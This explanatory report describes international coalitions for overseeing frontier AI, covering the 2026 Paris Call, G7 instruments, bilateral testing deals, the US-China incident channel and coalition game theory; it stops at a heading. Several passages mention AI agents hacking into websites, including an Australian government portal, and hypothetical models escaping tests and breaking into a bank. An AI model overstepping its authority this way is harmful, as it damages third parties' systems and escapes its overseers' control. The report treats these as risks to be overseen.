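# International coalitions for frontier AI oversight at G7 level: how they form, who signs, and how they differ from bilateral deals and treaties

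## What a G7-level AI coalition is and which instruments it can use

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal club of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Since 2023, members have used G7 summits and follow-up meetings to seek common rules for testing, reporting on and restraining the most capable AI models. Some of these efforts have produced coalitions, meaning groups of three or more governments, with or without companies, that accept a common text or programme on AI oversight. The latest is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which heads of government and company chiefs signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by France, which held the G7 presidency that year.

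The label "G7-level" describes how such a group is convened better than who belongs to it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Canada and France belong to the G7. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society organisations also signed.

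### Frontier models and oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*, which covered the first AI safety summit in 2023, similarly describes "frontier AI" as shorthand for the largest models with the widest range of abilities. The definition is relative, so the models it covers change as new ones appear. Governments could make it more precise by setting a threshold, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. The full text of the Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains no such threshold or any other definition of a frontier model, which leaves some room for argument over whether the Call covers a given model. The companies that train frontier models are called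 developers, laboratories or labs.

Oversight is a looser term, which in this field covers four activities. The first is testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks or build a chemical or biological weapon, and for signs that it might escape human control. The developer can run these tests itself, or let them be run by a qualified outside body (third-party evaluation) or a government's AI security institute, a public body that tests advanced models.

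Disclosure means that the developer shares what a model can do, where it fails and which risks the developer has found. Incident reporting happens after something has gone wrong. For example, if a model gets into a computer system without permission, the developer tells a government, or one government tells another, quickly enough for others to protect themselves.

The last activity is stopping a model, which can mean pausing its training, withdrawing it from customers or shutting it down. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised mechanisms to shut down models within their own control, including during training and internal use. The Call gave governments no authority to order a shutdown, but some can act on their own. According to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence*, a US government directive forced Anthropic to take its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline shortly before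 the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026. No coalition was involved in the directive.

### How the G7 works

The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7*. Unlike the United Nations and NATO, it has no charter or staff, so it cannot join a treaty in its own name and has no employees to check whether members keep their promises. Its influence comes from the size of its members' economies. *What does G7 do*, a primer from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, puts their combined output in 2025 at about $55 trillion, roughly 45 percent of the world economy, without counting the EU.

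The country holding the presidency does the work that a secretariat would otherwise do. It chooses the priorities, organises the summit and the ministers' meetings, and decides which outsiders to invite. The presidency rotates among the seven countries each calendar year: Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The EU never holds the presidency, but the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission take part.

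This gives the host a lot of say over whether AI comes up at all. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that leaders at the June 2025 summit in Canada mostly left frontier AI governance aside, two years after the G7 had pioneered voluntary guidelines on it. On 17 June 2026, France dedicated a working lunch to the subject, according to the Japanese prime minister's office (首相官邸, *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット*, 2026). The host's preferences are probably only part of the explanation, since Shamir and Khullar saw the 2025 omission as one sign of a broader global shift.

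Most of the negotiating happens before the leaders arrive at the summit. Each leader appoints a sherpa, a senior aide who acts as chief negotiator, and the sherpas meet through the year to settle the wording. Staff support them. In France, for example, a director-general at the foreign ministry serves as deputy ("sous-sherpa"), and a department there prepares the sherpas' meetings. After the summit, the governments record the outcomes in joint declarations, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*.

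The G7 has no voting rules or other procedural guidelines. Members "usually" decide by consensus, according to *About G7*, a page on a website devoted to G7 and G20 documents. In practice, one determined government can keep a sentence out of a joint text. At the 2017 summit in Taormina, Italy, the seven agreed on trade, terrorism and most other subjects but not on climate and energy, according to *The G7 Group* by the German environment ministry (BMUV). A host in that situation can weaken the sentence until everyone accepts it, publish a summary in its own name, or take the stronger wording outside the G7 and collect signatures from whoever is willing. The Paris Call resembles the last option, though the French government may have had other reasons for it.

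### The instruments, from loosest to firmest

A chair's summary, or chair's statement, is the loosest instrument. The presidency writes down what it thinks the meeting concluded and publishes it on its own responsibility. It has no parties, so nobody can breach it, and a government that dislikes a passage can say that the chair spoke for itself. For example, the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI security and the protection of young people online, and the meeting led to a chair's statement on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a high-level expert group as one option under discussion. A chair's statement suits an idea at that stage because it lets the host put a proposal on record before anyone has to accept it.

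The participants in a political declaration adopt the text themselves. It states their commitments but creates no duties under international law. Anyone the organisers admit can join. In November 2023, the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration were all public authorities (28 countries and the EU), according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023). The Paris Call, also a political declaration, has companies and civil society groups as co-signatories, meaning that they sign the same text as other kinds of parties.

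A signatory that breaks a political declaration faces criticism and perhaps a cooler welcome at the next meeting, but no court case. Critics of the Paris Call raised this point. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, objects to nothing in the text but expects it to fail unless regulators follow up, because voluntary promises by the industry have failed before. He grants that such a statement signals a government's approach.

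Declarations can also be a step toward stronger instruments. In September 2026, twenty countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly that urged member states to explore a new international institution but did not create one. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists the powers they had in mind: setting standards, enabling verification, and convening states when models cross certain levels of capability.

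In a company pledge, developers make the promises, usually at a governments' summit and with governments' encouragement. The best-known pledges were made at the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies undertook to assess their frontier models for potential harms and to set thresholds at which the risks become "intolerable". If they could not reduce the risks, they would not develop or deploy the model, as The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reports. That promise is more demanding than most governments have made in a declaration, so the order of the middle instruments is arguable. Legally, though, a pledge is about as weak as a declaration. A company that breaks one damages its reputation. It might also face action under national law, for instance if a regulator treated the pledge as a misleading statement to customers or investors, but the legal force would then come from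 that law.

The G7's own contribution of this type is a code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its 2023 presidency. The code lists eleven actions that organisations developing advanced AI systems should take. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 added a reporting framework, which Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* describes as an extensive questionnaire on a company's incidents, its handling of risks and its other commitments. Answering is voluntary, but unlike a bare pledge, a published answer gives outsiders something to compare with the company's behaviour.

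A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement for cooperation, usually without legal force. Governments, their agencies and companies can all sign one. In August 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to their new models. Memorandums tend to be more practical than declarations because they deal with who shares what with whom. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* contains a similar agreement on the two countries' AI safety institutes. In wording typical of such agreements, both governments "expect" their institutes to work together on reports about AI risk and "recognise the value" of the work. If one side stops cooperating, the other can normally only complain or stop too.

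A document's title does not settle its legal status. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. Careful drafters therefore state in a memorandum that it creates no legal obligations.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. Only states and international organisations can be parties, so a company such as OpenAI could not join one. Signing alone does not normally bind a government, because most important treaties also require ratification, a later formal act that often needs a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is an example of a treaty on AI. When a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can demand that it stop and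 repair the damage. If the breach is serious enough, they may suspend their own obligations, and they can go to a court or an arbitrator if the parties have accepted one. Treaties affect companies indirectly, through the national laws that governments pass to implement them.

### Attending, endorsing and being bound

News reports often confuse these three, which is easy to do with the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises a communiqué from the Élysée, the French president's office, which says that the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the US treasury secretary, attended Emmanuel Macron's meeting. Attendance requires little of a government and commits it to nothing. Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* reports that Minoru Kihara, Japan's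 chief cabinet secretary, said his government took part to present its own thinking.

Endorsing the text is a separate decision. According to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026), Japan did not endorse the outcome document, and Kihara explained the next day that the government was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any particular approach. Yet Global News and the Dutch government both counted Japan among the first endorsers. The nine governments on the Dutch list are the eight whose leaders attended, plus France, so the list may have been copied from the guest list. It could still be right about Britain and Sierra Leone, because the six names on the Canadian list date from the first day and the Call stayed open to new endorsements.

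The confusion comes partly from the type of instrument. A treaty has a depositary, an office that keeps the authentic text and records who has joined, but a political declaration usually does not. In this case, even the wording varies between copies. The Élysée's copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas where the signatories say results are urgently needed, but the Canadian copy omits the word from that passage.

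The attendees and the signatories can also differ. Executives of seven companies took part in the meeting, in person or by video, but the Canadian list has ten companies, so some seem to have signed without an executive taking part. The United States sent its treasury secretary but did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It had done much the same at an earlier summit in Paris, which drew participants from more than 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that 58 countries backed the statement and that the United States and Britain did not.

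Signing the Paris Call does not legally bind any signatory. Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards, which could be mistaken for a legal obligation, but the standards are those that national authorities set or recognise. If a country has made such standards compulsory, developers there must follow them whether or not they signed. In other countries, signing adds a public promise to follow them.

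### Timeline

- May 2023: G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process; its code of conduct for developers follows in October.
- November 2023: 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration in Britain.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies make safety pledges on frontier models at the Seoul AI Summit.
- June 2024: Italy hosts the G7 summit that leads to the voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima code.
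- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- June 2025: G7 leaders meet in Kananaskis, Canada, and largely pass over frontier AI.
- 17 June 2026: G7 leaders discuss AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic over lunch at Evian.
- 22 September 2026: Twenty countries call at the UN General Assembly for stronger oversight of AI.
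- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council holds a meeting on AI.
- 20 October 2026: An online meeting of G7 digital ministers produces a chair's statement on AI security.
- 9 November 2026: Governments, companies and civil society groups sign the Paris Call.

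## Choosing between a bilateral deal, a small group and a universal body

A government that wants an agreement on frontier AI has to choose an instrument and decide how many parties it needs. These choices are partly separate, since a memorandum can have two parties or ten, and a treaty can bind two states or nearly all of them. A bilateral arrangement is between two governments, or between a government and a developer. A small group, such as the signatories of the Paris Call, picks its own members. A universal body is open to every state, which for most purposes means the United Nations and its 193 members.

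### What each format is good for

Secrecy is the main reason to keep a deal to two parties. A developer that hands over an unreleased model exposes its trade secrets, and the tests can reveal dangerous information, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

Two parties can also settle more detail, such as which staff get access, on whose computers, for how many days, and what they may publish. Sixteen parties could in theory write the same clauses, but all sixteen would have to agree to them, and the wording tends to move toward what the most reluctant party will accept.

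Speed is a more mixed advantage of a bilateral deal. Two governments can usually finish a text faster than twenty, but the arrangement ends if either one leaves, whereas a larger agreement like the Paris Call would survive if Norway left.

The obvious weakness of a bilateral deal is that it covers only two countries. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report. A warning system between Washington and Beijing would not require anyone to tell Australia about such an incident. A small group would help only if Australia belonged to it, while a universal body would include Australia from the start.

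A universal body also has the best claim to legitimacy, meaning that countries are more likely to accept rules they helped make. China often makes a similar argument. On 16 November 2026, its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA (2026). She was answering a question about a US-led group that China does not belong to, so China had an interest in objecting. Countries with no developers of their own could make the same objection with less self-interest.

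The drawback of a universal body is that it has to find wording acceptable to governments that disagree about the basics. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The UN can still run scientific panels and dialogues without full American support, but a UN rule on frontier models that the United States rejected would not cover most of the leading developers.

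A small group is a compromise between a bilateral deal and a universal body. It can leave out governments that would block a text, and its members can pool testing staff or agree on common standards. The United States also uses small groups when the subject suits it. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, it announced the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. The ten agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative that began in December 2025. The declaration has little to do with testing models, but it suggests that Washington was not objecting to small groups as such when it refused to sign the Paris Call.

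### Deals between a government and one developer

The United States has agreements with five developers. Its AI Safety Institute signed the first two, memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A spokesperson described both as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

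*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the institute's parent agency, NIST, describes how the testing works. Developers give the institute models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Removing these safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, lets testers see capabilities that the model would otherwise refuse to use. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The institute can also keep testing models after release. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

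In June 2026, Trump ordered a broader, voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

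It is easy to defend keeping a model's weaknesses confidential. Secrecy about the rules for testing the model is harder to defend, and it also prevents foreign governments from copying those rules.

There is also some doubt about what the US institute can do with its access. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will soften the institute's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it money and influence.

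Britain has nearly the opposite problem, because its AI Security Institute is well funded but the country depends on foreign developers. The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, although much of their content concerns public services and research. The institute had already been testing American models for some time. In September 2026, however, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and gave no explanation.

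The next month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, attributes this to British lobbying in Washington. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

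The US government can therefore interrupt a deal between Britain and an American developer without having signed it. The same is presumably true of newer arrangements elsewhere, such as the memorandum of cooperation that Anthropic signed with Japan's AI safety institute in October 2025. A second agreement, between the two governments, could give some protection, but Britain's experience with such agreements has been uneven.

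### Deals between two governments

Britain and the United States agreed a memorandum on AI testing on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a more detailed basis for a partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes, whose creation both governments had announced five months earlier. The institutes were to collaborate on research, safety evaluations and guidance, share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In late 2024 they published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

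Neither country seems to have formally ended the memorandum, but most of its circumstances have changed. Both governments that agreed it have since lost office. Both institutes have new names, the American one has stopped publishing, and by autumn 2026 a British minister had to negotiate for access that the partnership might once have made routine. Memorandums often fall out of use without being formally ended, so it is hard to tell on a given date whether one is still working.

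The two countries signed a much wider memorandum in September 2025, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. Evaluating AI systems is a small part of it. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments say only that they "intend to collaborate".

Three months later the United States suspended the technology deal with Britain. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, said that Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks. The American complaints included British rules on food and industrial goods, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025). Officials tentatively resumed work in February 2026, starting with nuclear technology and a possible summit on fusion, according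 to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

AI evaluation stopped along with everything else in the deal, although no one had complained about it, because two governments can use any subject as leverage over any other. A larger group gives some protection against this. The United States could still have left a six-country testing programme over British food rules, but it would also have ended its cooperation with four countries that had no part in the dispute.

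Britain's partnership with Canada has been steadier. The two governments announced it in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reproduces their statement, which sets out plans for compatible security standards, regular exchanges on evaluation methods, and sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The governments promise only to explore the more ambitious items, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership may also be steadier because neither country controls the other's access to the leading American models, so each has less to withhold.

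### The US-China incident channel

The arrangement between the United States and China is about warnings rather than testing. If AI agents escaped from a test at an American lab and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A message from Washington within the hour, naming the lab responsible and explaining how to block the agents, might stop Beijing from retaliating. The same would apply if a Chinese model escaped and Beijing warned Washington.

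Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create such a channel at their Washington summit in September 2026, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and that the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and wrote that the next exchange would be in November. About the incident channel, both governments wrote only that they had agreed to establish one.

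Trump soon described the limits of the cooperation, telling reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That would rule out anything like the access that American developers give to the US and British institutes, but the two governments could still exchange warnings, since a government can report an escaped model without handing it over.

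By mid-November the emergency channel had "yet to become operational", according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed it in September. In the meantime, senior officials contacted each other directly. Bessent said the two sides would use the APEC meeting in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

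Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account said they pledged greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

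The new understanding goes further than the one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in a few seconds counts as involved.

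Press reports of Bessent's remarks and of the Chinese account do not mention the incident channel starting work, so it was probably still a plan on 20 November. The two governments have moved faster on their Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

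To be useful, the channel would need named contacts on duty at all hours, a shared idea of what counts as an incident, and some confidence that the other side will answer. The other side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments can also pass on only what they know, and labs may not tell them about every incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

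### Seventy-five deals or one text

The number of bilateral deals needed also grows quickly with the number of parties. The Canadian list of Paris Call signatories has six states and ten companies. To replace the common text with bilateral deals, the states would need 15 among themselves (6 × 5 ÷ 2) and 60 with the companies (6 × 10). The total is 75, not counting agreements between companies or any involving the four civil society groups.

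The gap widens as membership grows. A seventh state would need 16 new deals, six with the other states and ten with the companies, but only one signature to join the common text. Covering all 193 UN members would take 18,528 deals between states alone.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the saving. Bahrain and Norway may have nothing to negotiate with each other about testing frontier models. Many of the 60 deals with companies could be copies of one template, and a government that trusted France's test results would not need its own deal with every developer. A dozen well-chosen agreements might achieve most of what the 75 would. But someone would still have to choose them, and the countries with the least to offer would probably get none.

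The common text also has drawbacks, most importantly the loss of confidential access. A developer will lend a model without safeguards to one institute with secure computers and staff the developer has vetted or at least met. It is unlikely to promise six governments the same access in a public document, and the signatories could not publish the details of the tests without helping attackers.

A shared text also cannot be tailored to each company. OpenAI and Mistral AI sign the same sentences, although they differ in size, products and the governments they answer to. A government cannot use the text to trade, for example, computing power or access to health data for earlier access to a model. Changing the terms is also harder. The US institute renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic without consulting anyone else, but if any signatory rejected an amendment to the Paris Call,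 two versions would be in circulation.

Governments can avoid some of these losses by using both formats. Canada renewed its partnership with Britain weeks before it signed the Paris Call. Canada gets public commitments from companies through the Call and can use the partnership to exchange material that neither government would publish.

### How many members a coalition can hold

Large groups look attractive when we count deals, but countries also need a reason to join and stay. Economists have studied this problem mostly through environmental agreements. If a few countries cut their pollution, every country benefits from the cleaner air, including those that did nothing. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the cuts to others, and no world government can force it to contribute.

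In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. He found that such agreements can attract many countries when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway, but only a few when it would add a lot.

An example with invented numbers and identical states shows why. Each coalition member gives up 10 units, perhaps by funding inspectors and delaying its own developers. Its contribution makes every state, including itself, safer by an amount worth 3 units. With *n* members, each member gains 3*n* − 10 and each outsider gains 3*n*.

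| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 |

Three members would each lose 1, so they would not start. Four is the smallest group that gains, since each member receives 12 and pays 10. If one of the four left to collect 9 for free, the other three would be losing money and would presumably stop too. All four stay in to avoid ending up with nothing.

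A fifth state has no such reason to take part. If it stays outside, it receives 12 and gives up nothing. If it joins, it receives 15 and gives up 10, which leaves 5. Joining leaves it 7 worse off, so it will join only if it gains a benefit reserved for members and worth at least 7. The original four would need that benefit too, because in a group of five, any member can leave and count on the rest to continue.

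The gap remains 7 however large the coalition becomes, because a state that joins always gives up 10 and gets back 3 from its own contribution. With 20 such states, full membership would give each state 50, or 1,000 in total. In line with Barrett's pessimistic result, the stable coalition of four yields only 200 in total, and nearly all of it goes to the sixteen outsiders.

William Nordhaus proposed a solution in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a modest uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his model of fifteen world regions, no coalition that made large cuts was stable without penalties, but small tariffs were enough to keep a large one stable. In the illustration, a tariff that costs outsiders 7 works as well as a benefit worth 7 to members.

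The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. It began with a few dozen signatories, and every UN member eventually became a party. Countries joined partly because of the trade restrictions, but also because substitutes for the chemicals became cheap and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them.

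Large negotiations on trade and climate were failing, so Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, proposed a smaller format in his article *Minilateralism* (2009). He suggested inviting the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem. For climate change this was about 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced about three-quarters of emissions. He answered the complaint that this shuts out everyone else by saying that other countries could join later and that the large negotiations were not helping them either.

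### Where the model fits AI and where it fails

The temptation to let others pay exists in AI. If Britain spends money on finding a dangerous flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, users in every country are safer. The theory also explains why the number of signatures on a declaration is poor evidence of its strength. In February 2025, 58 countries supported the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, which required very little of them. Far fewer would have done so if the text had required each of them to delay its own developers by six months.

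Benefits that can be withheld from outsiders are easier to find in AI than in climate policy, where everyone shares the cleaner air. An AI developer can decide which governments see a model early and which companies can use it to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Britain's efforts to regain access in 2026 suggest that governments value such access highly.

A G7-level coalition may not control the benefit of early access to models. Several of the developers that could offer it signed the Paris Call, but the US government did not, and it has already told two of them to hold models back. France and Canada could offer other benefits, such as computing power, public contracts or access to their markets. It is hard to judge whether these would be worth the equivalent of 7 to a hesitant government.

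The model's least realistic assumption is that all states are alike. Suppose instead that one large state is home to most of the leading developers. When it joins, it makes every state safer by 12, while each small state that joins adds only 1. Joining still costs 10. Ten small states acting together would just break even, while the large state would gain 2 by acting alone. What a coalition can achieve then depends almost entirely on whether the large state joins, rather than on the number of members.

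On those numbers the United States should restrain its developers whatever other countries do. But President Trump, in a November CBS interview quoted by Khaleej Times, said "I don't mind guardrails" but that he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. If falling behind is the main cost of restraint, the cost is not a fixed 10, because it shrinks when China accepts similar limits. A deal between the two could then sustain itself as long as each could see that the other was keeping to it. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and it is easier to solve than the temptation to free-ride. But this holds only if both sides prefer shared restraint to winning, and Trump's remark in September that the United States would keep its lead makes that doubtful, at least for him.

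Some of the benefits also do not add up as they do in the illustration. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett separates problems in which contributions accumulate from those that depend on the single best effort or on the weakest one. Finding a flaw in a model is close to a best-effort problem, because one excellent institute may be enough if it shares what it finds. Keeping a dangerous model from escaping is closer to a weakest-link problem. Nine careful developers cannot make up for a tenth with unguarded systems, so a coalition that covers 90 percent of the industry could remove much less than 90 percent of the danger.

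The classic theory leaves out companies and assumes that firms obey what governments decide. In frontier AI, however, a handful of developers hold the models, the test results and much of the expertise, and some can act before their governments do. If Naím's test applied to frontier AI, the smallest effective group would probably be the United States, China and perhaps a dozen developers. The Paris Call includes neither government, but it does include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important American developers.

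## Convening a coalition at a G7 summit: Hiroshima 2023 and Evian 2026

A host can use a G7 summit to open a negotiation or to close one. Japan opened negotiations on AI at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and about five months later the G7 had a code of conduct for AI developers. The Evian summit, hosted by France in June 2026, produced one paragraph on frontier AI in a statement about the economy. President Macron got a fuller text in November from a largely different group of governments.

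### Hiroshima: a mandate with a deadline

The Hiroshima AI Process was a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. By the following spring the G7 governments were reacting to it separately. Italy's data protection authority had forced OpenAI to suspend the service there for about four weeks. The EU was rewriting its draft AI Act to cover such systems, and the United States had no comparable law. At the end of April, the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, and agreed that their countries' different rules should at least be compatible.

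In their communiqué of 20 May, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. They suggested subjects, including copyright, transparency and disinformation, but proposed no rules. They also named two outside bodies to help: the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies with a large research staff in Paris, and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had started.

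The modest mandate was probably easier to agree on because no leader had to accept a rule in Hiroshima and officials could bargain over the wording during the summer. The OECD surveyed the members and wrote a report on the risks that worried them most, with disinformation near the top. At an online meeting on 7 September, ministers decided to draft guiding principles and a code of conduct. In October the European Commission gave companies and other outsiders about a week to comment on draft principles.

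The leaders published both texts on 30 October, 163 days after the mandate and two days before the Bletchley summit opened in Britain. The principles and the code cover the same eleven points, but the code is more detailed. For example, it lists dangers that developers should test for, such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Ministers completed a wider policy framework in December, and the leaders endorsed it before Japan's presidency ended.

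### Why the code is for companies that did not negotiate it

The code is for "organizations developing advanced AI systems", according to its full title. Those organisations, mostly companies, were not parties to the negotiations. The governments consulted some of them, but only governments and the EU approved the wording.

The governments wrote a code for companies because developers decide how to test a model and when to release it. They could have promised each other to regulate developers instead, but they disagreed about regulation. The EU wanted a binding law, while Japan preferred guidance. The Biden administration had started with voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more in September. A code for companies let all of them agree without changing their own plans. Each jurisdiction can carry out the code's actions in its own way, and the leaders presented it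 as something to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules.

Keeping companies out of the drafting spared governments from choosing which ones to include and prevented any developer from vetoing a sentence about its own conduct. The drafters still had some idea of what companies would tolerate, since the American promises already covered outside testing, security and labels for AI-generated content.

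But the leaders could only "call on" developers to commit to the code, so a company that ignored it broke no promise. More than a year after the code was published, the reporting framework from Italy's presidency gave companies a way to show that they had adopted it.

Countries outside the G7 could also back the texts, but they joined too late to change them. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that supported the process, and 49 countries and regions joined at the start.

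### The order that changed the agenda at Evian

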